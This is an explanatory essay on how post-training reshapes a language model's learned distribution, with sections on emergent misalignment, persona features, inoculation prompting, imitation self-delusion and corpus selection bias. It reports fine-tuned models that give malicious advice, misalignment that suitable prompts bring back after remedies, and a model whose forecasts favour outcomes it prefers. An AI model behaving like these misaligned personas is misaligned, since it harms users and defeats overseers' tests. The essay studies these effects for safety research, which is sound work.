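In most cases, though, developers choose the reward rather than observing it. They often calculate it with a second model trained on people's judgements of which response is better. Korbak and colleagues report that in two such projects, pairs of annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. Doubling every reward would make the "evidence" much stronger, although nobody would have learned anything new.

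Changing β similarly changes how much evidence the reward counts as. Suppose a base model gives two kinds of reply equally often, and readers find the first kind polite with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. If the reward is the log of these probabilities, β = 1 raises the share of the first kind to 75%. Halving β squares the likelihoods and raises that share to 90%, as if a second, independent reader had also found every reply polite. In the earlier example, the probability of admitting uncertainty would rise to only 7% with β = 0.5, but to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

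Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The theorem doesn't determine the distribution of a model stopped early. Korbak and colleagues also mention that, throughout training, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, which their account doesn't explain.

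If the base model gives a behaviour a probability of zero, no reward can raise it. Language models rarely give a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny one has much the same effect. With β = 0.2, raising a behaviour from one in a trillion to an even chance would require a reward advantage of about 5.5 points. The model would also have to produce the behaviour during training before a reward could reinforce it, and it almost certainly wouldn't do so in a million attempts.

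The hypotheses in this theorem are responses, not personas. If the base model is a mixture of personas, the formula multiplies each persona's weight by the average of exp(r/β) over its responses, but it also changes how each persona responds. So we can't tell from the mathematics whether training mostly selects personas or alters them.

The theorem also doesn't explain why training on one kind of prompt should affect responses to another. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the optimum for that prompt is the base model's distribution, so training on code would leave answers about politics unchanged. The persona theory predicts that they would change, because the same Assistant writes the code and answers the questions about politics.

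### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with responses that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most informative control, in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course.

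Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, whichever field they came from. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

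The misaligned models misbehave only some of the time. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues, who got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a misalignment rate of 27.7% in one experiment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a base model learns many personas, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the malicious personas because they make the bad advice more probable, which lowers the training loss. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million components. They picked the components whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time.

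The component with the largest effect was named the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The kind of bad advice also mattered. Models trained on absurdly wrong answers gave more satirical replies, and a component linked to sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. In models trained on subtly wrong answers, a component linked to understatement was more active. We would expect this if the models were inferring a type of author, since a joker is more likely to give an absurd answer and a deceiver a plausible one. But Wang and colleagues compared the sarcasm component in only one training run per dataset.

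Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, yet the model became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". They think the training may have drawn on a representation already present in the model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this possibility more directly. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a small set of directions in the model's activity, and these directions existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed them from the activity throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but removing them from the weight updates instead left it at 26.6%. Adding them to a model with no such fine-tuning produced misalignment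 rates of up to 45.4%. These results make it less likely that the misalignment is an accidental side effect of changes to the weights. The directions could still represent something less specific than a character, such as harmfulness in general.

### Did the persona theory predict this?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Their failure is understandable, because the persona theory could also have accommodated the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If careless programmers in the table added security holes as often as saboteurs did, the careless programmer would stay ten times as likely as the saboteur, regardless of the number of examples. The fine-tuned model would then write bad code but not behave maliciously.

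A defender can reply that many of the vulnerabilities in the training data look deliberate. That is plausible, but it is a claim about likelihoods, and researchers should check it before the experiment. They could prompt a base model to write as each kind of programmer, measure how probable the training responses are in each case, and use the results to predict how the fine-tuned model will behave.

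Some existing methods come close to this. Chen and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), found directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits and proposed using them to flag suspicious training data before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They refer to "model priors", but they measured internal activity rather than a probability distribution over hypotheses. Their result shows that the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the model was like beforehand, which is consistent with almost any explanation.

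The Bayesian theory also makes predictions about mixed data. If the helper and the saboteur in the table were the only personas, the evidence would favour the helper until about 34% of the examples contained a security hole. Wang and colleagues kept the number of examples at 6,000 and varied the share of bad ones. They also found thresholds, with misalignment appearing at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But with thousands of examples, a Bayesian choosing between two fixed personas would switch almost completely from one to the other. In these experiments, the misalignment was only mild at first, and the toxic persona component was already more active at 5% bad examples. A larger range of personas could produce a gradual change, but someone would need to specify them in advance.

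*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increases broad misalignment. This result also fits Bayesian reasoning better than it fits the idea that bad data simply accumulates. If all the bad advice is about medicine, the author might be malicious or might just be a bad doctor. If the author also gives bad advice about cars and money, the second explanation is much less likely.

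*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* attributes emergent misalignment to inductive bias. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but training tends to find the general solution because it is more stable and efficient. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about an author. But the base model's existing representation of malicious characters may be why the general solution is efficient, so the two explanations are compatible. To distinguish them, researchers would need a case in which the most efficient change to the network and the most probable author lead to different behaviour.

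### Changing what an example implies

Writing insecure code is not a sign of malice if the user asked for it. Inoculation prompting uses this idea to limit the side effects of training. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and remove it when people use the model. Anthropic reports that when it explicitly asked Claude to cheat during training, Claude no longer expressed a desire for world domination.

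Bayes' rule explains why this could work. Suppose that the helper, the careless programmer and the saboteur would all write insecure code 95% of the time when asked for it. Each example then multiplies all three weights by 0.95, and rescaling restores the original weights. The code is the same as before, but it provides no evidence about which of the three wrote it.

The inductive-bias explanation can also account for this result. If the instruction already makes insecure code probable, the model needs to change less to fit the training data. Both explanations predict a finding by Wichers and colleagues, cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), that inoculation works better when the prompt is better at eliciting the unwanted behaviour. In that paper's own experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models refused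 harmful requests. A prompt telling the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

Inoculation also doesn't stop a model from learning the behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) describing a malicious, evil assistant. With no system prompt, or one asking for a helpful and honest assistant, the models didn't show emergent misalignment. But the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent.

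The persona theory explains the first of these results, since the model had learned how an evil assistant behaves and was prompted to act as one. It explains the result for "You write secure code" less well, because a request for secure code isn't evidence that the Assistant is malicious. The model may instead have linked the misbehaviour to any system prompt that resembled the ones in training.

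Other remedies have the same weakness. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that diluting the bad data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards and inoculation could all hide emergent misalignment from general tests, but prompts that resembled the training data still triggered it. A Bayesian model could also behave this way. If it gave a saboteur persona a weight of only 0.5%, a prompt 200 times as likely under that persona as under the others would raise the weight to about 50%. A low rate of misbehaviour on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that a persona is gone.

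### Order, damage and repetition

If the order of training examples carries no information, a Bayesian should reach the same conclusion from them in any order. The result of fine-tuning does depend on order. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After only about 120 secure examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, although insecure code still made up 98% of the examples across both stages. When they instead mixed secure and insecure code in a single stage, 75% insecure code was enough to cause misalignment.

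A Bayesian might expect the Assistant's character to change over time, and so give more weight to recent examples. This would explain the rapid recovery, but it adds an assumption about how quickly characters change. Developers would effectively be setting that speed, because the learning rate determines how far each example moves the weights. They can also strengthen an update by training on the same examples twice, whereas a Bayesian learns nothing from rereading the same evidence.

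Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning schedules to see whether a model could fit narrow, harmful data without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss, so the outcome in that experiment didn't seem to depend much on the details of training.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that have little to do with evidence. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, it became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after 5 to 10 steps. Harmless examples shouldn't make a malicious author more probable, so more likely the training disrupted some of what the model had learned earlier, including from safety training.

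### Skills and goals that no persona had

Post-training also teaches models things that aren't in the corpus. For instance, a developer may invent a format for calling a search engine or running a program, and train its assistant to use it. No author in the corpus used that format, so training can't have produced the skill just by selecting an author.

Supporters of the persona theory can answer that the Assistant has learned a new skill but kept its character, as a person does when starting a new job. This is reasonable, but it means that post-training changes how a persona behaves, p(y | x, k), as well as how probable it is, p(k | x). Bayes' rule describes only the change in p(k | x). If the theory allowed any amount of change in p(y | x, k), it would be compatible with every possible result of training. To be testable, it has to specify which traits will stay fixed while the model learns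 new skills.

The problem becomes more serious as developers use more reinforcement learning. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters. A language model starts with many characters, and adapting one of them during training may be easier than building something new. Anthropic is unsure how long this will remain true, and notes that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025.

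Anthropic also leaves open whether personas account for all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour today. For example, suppose developers reward a model for keeping people in conversation. It might learn to play several characters and switch between them whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then work to hold the user's attention, even if no character had that goal. Studying each character separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

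One experiment suggests that post-training can also affect the text a model predicts for the user. Researchers wrote a message in which a user promised to flip a coin and then ask for help with an easy dice problem if it landed heads, or with poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with heads and tails swapped, the model gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the task Claude had preferred in other tests. The base model usually gave each side about 50%.

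The Assistant's character does not affect how a user's coin lands, so changing the probabilities of possible Assistants should not have changed this forecast. The Assistant's traits may have spread to the model's predictions about other people, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. A Bayesian explanation is also possible if the hypotheses are kinds of document rather than kinds of Assistant. Post-training could have made the model expect documents in which events turn out as the Assistant would like, and in such documents the coin is more likely to land on the side the Assistant prefers.

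## Can a distribution learned from records be used to choose actions?

A model trained on records of what people did can act by predicting what a person would do next and then doing it. This works when the model has the same information as the person. When it has less, it can treat its own guess as the choice of someone who knew the answer, and more records of the same kind won't correct the mistake. A decision also depends on what each action would cause and how good the results would be, not just on which action is likely.

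### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem using two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model learns from records that list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

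The model is faultless as a predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens the left box, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it samples an action from its forecast of the expert and gets "left". Its history is now identical to one in which an expert opened the left box, so it again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have made the same prediction after "right", but the real chance of a prize is ½ in either case. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

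Bayes' rule shows where the error enters:

p(prize left | left opened) = p(left opened | prize left) × ½ / [p(left opened | prize left) × ½ + p(left opened | prize right) × ½]

If an expert chose the action, the two likelihoods are 1 and 0, and the result is 1. If a player chose it at random, both likelihoods are ½, and so is the result. The same rule applies in both cases, but the model has used the expert's likelihoods for an action that the expert didn't take.

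The causal correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), instead of an observation. If θ is the position of the prize, then

p(θ | do(a)) = p(θ)

p(prize | do(left)) = Σ p(prize | θ, left) × p(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The choice is no longer evidence about where the prize was, but it still matters for predicting what the player will find, and the model can learn from the result.

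This correction requires knowing whether the prize was in place before the choice, which the records don't show. If a host instead waited until someone opened a box and then slipped the prize into it, the records would be identical, with a prize in every opened box, but a random choice would guarantee the prize.

If a model treats its own actions as evidence of which action is best, that evidence can even outweigh the actions' poor results. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records pulls the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that treated its own pulls as evidence of which machine was best settled on a wrong one in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it pulled the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20, although that machine paid out only five times.

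This persistence occurs because an expert is six times as likely to pull a given machine if it is the best one, while a pull is three times as likely to fail if it isn't. If both the choice and the failure count as evidence, each failed pull doubles the odds that the machine is the best one, relative to any other. If the pull is treated as an intervention, only the failure counts, and the odds fall to a third of their previous value. With this correction, the model was mostly pulling the best machine by the end of all three runs.

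For a language model, the hidden variable can be any information that writers had and the model lacks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually looked it up, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on it in later sentences. The correction would count the user's words as evidence about the author, but not the model's own. If the prompt gives the author's name, the two methods agree because nothing relevant is hidden.

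### When do a model's own attempts solve the problem?

If the model opens boxes itself and then trains on the results, about half of its records of opening the left box will show a frog. The probability it assigns to a prize after "left" then falls to ½, without the model needing any information about causes.

Douglas and colleagues tested this remedy on a small transformer. In their game, a player opens a lock by setting 15 switches to match a secret code. The first ten positions in the code never change, and the last five are random in each game. The experts in the training records knew the whole code, so when they flipped one of the last five switches, it was reliably correct afterward. The researchers then trained the model on its own games, with failures marked as failures. This made its forecasts of the lock opening more realistic, reducing their KL divergence from the true distribution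 from 1.39 to 0.18. But the model's rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training couldn't reveal the five random positions.

The remedy depends on recording what really happened. If developers kept only the successful attempts at the two boxes, every remaining record of "left" would show a prize, and the model would again become certain that choosing left wins. Ortega and colleagues warn of a similar result if a model is trained on a web corpus that includes its own text, because its earlier guesses would then look like confirmation.

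They propose another method for cases where an expert is available during training. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the model trains to predict the expert's choice while its own action stays in the history. In the box game, the expert's choice is unrelated to the model's, so the model learns that its own choice carries no information. Old records can't replace the expert, because once the model departs from a recorded action, the rest of the record no longer describes what would happen next.

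In on-policy self-distillation, a more recent training method, a student model attempts a problem while a copy of it that can see the answer acts as a teacher, supplying target probabilities for each token. *DemoPSD* (2026) warns that the student can learn shortcuts that work only when the answer is available. It proposes following the teacher where the two models' probabilities roughly agree and relying more on the student where they diverge. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, the extra information distorts only a small fraction of the teacher's tokens.

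*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that this kind of training can also suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty while it reasons. That makes sense if the teacher has the answer, since it then has little need to check its steps. But those expressions may be useful to the student, which doesn't have the answer and may need to check.

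A model can also choose badly because it predicts its own future actions from other people's. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses, so the best first move is a diamond. But if the records come from players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of those players pick a heart later. Only a third of the winners began with a diamond, so a model that imitates winners will usually start with a heart.

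Training the model on its own wins helps here. The model always continues correctly after a diamond, so it wins every time it starts with a diamond and half the time it starts with a heart. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, raising the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of process converges on an optimal policy if the original model gives every action some probability.

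### Agents that read their own mistakes

Experiments since 2025 have tested a related problem, whether mistakes in a transcript lead a language model to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers in the history wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its last total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors didn't automatically produce new ones.

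Even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the transcript rose. This is a bad policy for a system that can do the sums, but it is what a good text predictor should do, because a transcript full of wrong sums probably comes from a source that will get the next one wrong too.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern.

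Reasoning doesn't always give this protection. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put a wrong solution into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer. They report that performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini could reason before answering. A user's suggestion can deserve some weight, but the model's own earlier answer deserves less because it may add no new information. Rewarding smaller models for correct answers in conversations with planted errors improved their results by 43–60% compared with the same training without the errors.

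These experiments show that models infer something about the source of a transcript from its mistakes, but not that an agent becomes certain of a hidden fact because it acted on a guess. To test this second claim directly, researchers could have an agent pick a box at random and state the chance that it holds a prize before opening it.

An agent can also have the right information and act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway. They also estimated how much value each action lost compared with the best action, given the position they decoded from the model's activity. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467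 to 0.268, although the decoded position became less precise.

The second finding is less certain because the researchers inferred the model's values from its actions. Before the model reasoned, the inferred values predicted only 29% of its new actions, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

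### What kind of document is this?

Under the prior framing, a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares a language model to a predictor of camera footage, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events lead to web pages and developers turn those pages into a corpus. A prompt fixes what the camera shows, and the model infers what could have produced it.

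A model's inference from a reported action depends on the information it already has about the person. If a prompt reports that a man has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. If the model has information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

This causes trouble when someone asks for an unprecedented result. Suppose that a prompt consists of the title and opening lines of a paper announcing a complete cure for Alzheimer's disease. Honest researchers write most medical papers, but they almost never write that one. With invented figures, Bayes' rule gives:

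| Source of the document | Share of similar documents | Chance of opening this way | Share after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful researcher | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8% |
| Mistaken or dishonest author | 6% | 1 in 10,000 | 55% |
| Novelist | 3% | 1 in 10,000 | 28% |
| AI system | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

A perfect predictor would then usually continue with an error or a story, even if it contained enough medical knowledge to do better. For a routine drug trial, the four chances would be closer together, and the careful researcher would remain much more likely than the alternatives.

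The user can add details to the prompt, such as the name of a respected journal, but that name could also appear in a novel. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the same point about news articles. The words "New York Times" above an article are weaker evidence that the newspaper published it than seeing it on the newspaper's website, and a prompt can normally supply only the words.

A particular concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that a model may predict the output of another AI system. The model would then write what it expects that system to write, and the system might have harmful aims. The paper therefore recommends steering the model towards predicting people who work without advanced AI. This is harder for more extraordinary results, because unaided people are less likely to have produced them.

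### How far does this apply to assistants?

The analysis fits base models best. Post-training teaches a model to treat a user's message as a request, so an assistant asked for a cure for Alzheimer's can reply that nobody has found one instead of continuing the request as a novel. Post-training may also change which persona is likely to reply. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses uncertainty about whether prediction is the best description of models after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

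There is also evidence that post-trained models respond differently to their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its next-token predictions had lower entropy (were more concentrated) when it read its own answers. The base model showed almost no difference. Among instruction-tuned models, the entropy difference was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

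A model would need some way to recognise its own words before it could treat them as actions and the user's words as observations. But it could recognise them without making the causal correction. If it is more confident after its own text, it might even be more likely to build on a bad guess. This greater confidence also appeared after fine-tuning on fixed examples, before any training on the model's own attempts, so it may partly reflect long practice at writing in the assistant's role. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of it to the model's internal measure of how surprising the last token was, and found a weaker form of this link in the base model.

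A model's training objective isn't enough to tell us how the model chooses its words. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction, though people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. Similarly, a model that learned by predicting tokens need not work by inferring what document it is in. Finding out whether a particular assistant makes that inference takes experiments like those with planted mistakes.

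### Why the distribution is a poor forecast of conduct

Even an exact measurement of a model's probabilities would describe its behaviour only under the conditions of the measurement. Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, and at a temperature of 1 the token that starts a harmful command has a probability of 1%. That probability falls to about 0.01% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 9% at a temperature of 2. Changing the prompt can have an even larger effect.

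A command to delete a folder is only text in a chat window, but if the model is connected to a tool that runs commands, the same text deletes the folder. The tool's output then becomes part of the next prompt, so the model's later behaviour depends on files and websites that were not part of the measurement.

Long tasks also lead to situations that the records don't cover. The experts in the padlock game never had to try a second code, so a model whose first code fails has no example of what to do next.

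Small error rates also compound over a long task, as they do in long generated sequences. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success and mistakes can't be repaired, the chance of completing the task falls to about half after 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this kind of calculation as an illustration, but in their experiments the error rate was not constant. The best model in one experiment got the first step right every time or nearly every time, yet its chance of having made no errors fell below half within 15 turns.

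Rare behaviour follows the same arithmetic. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.0001 in each independent trial, the probability that it appears at least once in 10,000 trials is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A developer who ran 10,000 tests would therefore have a 37% chance of never seeing the behaviour. If people then used the model a million times a day under the same conditions, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day. By the usual 95% standard, seeing no cases in 10,000 independent tests makes only rates above about 0.0003 implausible.

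Real trials may not be independent. If one prompt in 10,000 always triggers the behaviour and the rest never do, a developer could repeat one of the other prompts forever without seeing it. Testing many different prompts would be more informative. Within a long conversation, one lapse may make another more likely, as it did with the running totals.

### From what people do to what should be done

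"People often do this", "the model will often do this" and "this is what should be done" are different claims. Suppose a company's records show that clerks approved 90% of small invoices without opening the attachment, and the company now wants a language model to handle such invoices.

To predict that the model will do the same as the clerks, we need to assume that the records show the clerks' real habits, that training reproduced those habits, and that the model's prompt brings them out. We also need to assume that the temperature, the available tools and post-training leave the habits roughly unchanged. We can test each assumption, and the easiest test is to watch the model process invoices.

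We can conclude that the model should skip the attachments only if skipping them is the better choice for someone with the model's information. An accurate forecast can't establish this, just as the most common reply to a question need not be the best answer. Common practice is some evidence of good practice when people see and bear the consequences of their choices. But a clerk may skip an attachment out of boredom, or because she has just spoken to the supplier.

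The phone call plays the same role as the expert's knowledge of the boxes. Suppose a false invoice costs the company £500 and opening an attachment costs £1 in time. For a supplier the clerk has just spoken to, the chance of fraud might be 1 in 10,000. The expected loss from skipping the attachment is then 5p, so she is right to skip it. The model has no information about the call. If 1 in 200 invoices is false based on the information it has, the expected loss is £2.50 and it should open the attachment. The calculation also assumes that only the company's money matters. If checking delays payment to a small supplier who needs it this week, someone has to decide how much that delay matters, and the records can show only how clerks have treated such delays before.

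## How does an unrepresentative record of human life distort the prior?

People write down only a small and unusual part of what happens. A language model trained on their writing therefore learns frequencies that can differ widely from those in the world. This is a selection bias, and a larger corpus with the same bias doesn't correct it. The bias is a problem when someone uses the learned distribution as a prior over facts about the world, before considering the evidence in a prompt.

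### From an event to a corpus

Before an event can appear in a training corpus, somebody has to write about it and publish the text or put it online. A crawler (a program that downloads web pages) has to find the text, and the developers' filters have to keep it. The developers then decide how often the model will see text of that kind.

Each stage favours some content. Few people publish their shopping lists, and crawlers can't reach private messages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the list of banned words used to filter C4, a widely used web corpus, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Developers also add text that hardly anyone would write unprompted. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions near the end of training so that their models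 would be familiar with the format of a later test.

Small preferences multiply. If five stages each make one kind of event 1.5 times as likely to get through as another, the corpus over-represents the first kind by a factor of 7.6. In symbols,

p_text(x) ∝ p_world(x) × s(x)

where p_world(x) is how common x is in the world and s(x) is the chance that a case of x reaches the corpus. Only the ratios between values of s matter. If every kind of event had the same small chance of getting through, the text would have the right proportions.

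### Green bananas

Suppose 10% of bananas are green and the rest are yellow, and writers mention the colour of 40% of the green ones, because green is unusual, but only 2% of the yellow ones. Out of 1,000 bananas, writers then mention the colour of 40 green ones and 18 yellow ones, so green makes up 69% of the colour mentions. This is called reporting bias, a kind of selection bias in which people mention the unusual more often than the ordinary.

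More text doesn't correct this bias. As the number of independent colour mentions grows from 1,000 to a million, the standard error of the share of "green" falls from about 1.5 percentage points to about 0.05, but the estimate settles on 69% instead of the true 10%. Nobody could detect the error from the mentions alone, because the share would be the same if 69% of bananas were green and writers mentioned every colour equally often. Correcting the estimate takes outside information about writers' habits.

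A correct update also leaves the error in place. Suppose a prompt contains evidence that is five times as likely if a banana is yellow as if it is green. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of green to 2% if the prior is the true 10%, but only to 31% if the prior is 69%. Because writers are 20 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana, the odds of green are 20 times too high both before and after the update.

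As a forecast of what writers put, 69% is exactly right. The mistake is to read it as a probability about bananas.

Even if a corpus greatly misrepresents how common something is, it can still accurately reflect how much the odds have changed, provided that writers' habits stay the same. For example, if the true odds of green rise from 1:9 to 1:4, the odds in the text rise by the same factor of 2.25.

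### When two million answers are worth four hundred

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between the quantity and being in the sample. For the bananas, the quantity is 1 for green and 0 for yellow, f is 0.058, σ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.49. The formula gives an error of 0.59, which is the gap between 69% and 10%.

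A much smaller correlation can do great damage in a large population. From a survey about the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, so his supporters were very slightly less likely to respond. He then imagined that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with the same bias. If the true share was 50%, the error would be

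−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. Someone who treated the sample as random would calculate a margin of error of only 0.06 points.

To express this loss, Meng asks how large a random sample would have to be to have the same average squared error. The answer is close to

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = (0.01/0.99) × 40,000 ≈ 404

The 2.3 million answers therefore give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. Random sampling is more accurate because it keeps ρ at around 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For American voters in 2016 that is about 0.00007, so a correlation of 0.005 is about 76 times larger than random sampling would produce. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because collecting more data in a biased way makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

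Real surveys show the same effect. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger had a median of 25,000 weekly responses and a median effective sample size of 2. The smaller had about 2,700 responses and an effective sample size of 9. In the United States, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a poll of about 1,000 more carefully selected people was less biased than two far larger surveys.

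In a reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's framework covers only selection errors. People can also misunderstand a question or give a false answer, and a calculation that leaves this out may attribute errors to sampling when they have another cause. The reply also points out that the correlation does not show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Meng himself applies the formula only where the recorded values can be trusted.

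Meng's numbers don't transfer to a language model. Nobody can define the population that a web corpus samples, so f and ρ have no clear values. A single event may appear in thousands of documents, and many documents describe events that never happened. A model also does more than average its training text. It can learn from an encyclopedia's explicit statement that bananas are usually yellow, even if most passing mentions of a banana's colour describe a green one.

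Two parts of the analogy do hold. Part of the error depends on how the sample was selected and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Meng also stresses that a dataset's quality depends on the question, because each quantity has its own correlation with being recorded. The same corpus can be an excellent sample of English spelling and a terrible sample of what people do on an ordinary afternoon. Its selection bias also can't be measured from the corpus alone, because it contains no information about the cases it left out. Meng could estimate ρ for the election only because the official result supplied the true figure.

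### What writers leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, warned that programs which gather facts by counting phrases would learn a distorted picture of the world. In a very large collection of web text, they found "murdered" far more often than "breathed" or "blinked". Writers rarely mention that people breathe because readers already know it.

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models pick up such distortions. They asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and compared the answers with the colours given in text and with language models' predictions. The models' colour distributions correlated more strongly with the text than with people's answers. Models also trained on images matched people's answers better, as we would expect if missing information was the problem.

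A model doesn't necessarily reproduce the frequencies in its corpus. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models could generalise well enough to give ordinary but rarely mentioned actions more plausible probabilities than the raw counts would. But the models also overestimated the probability of very rare actions, sometimes making the distortion worse than in the corpus.

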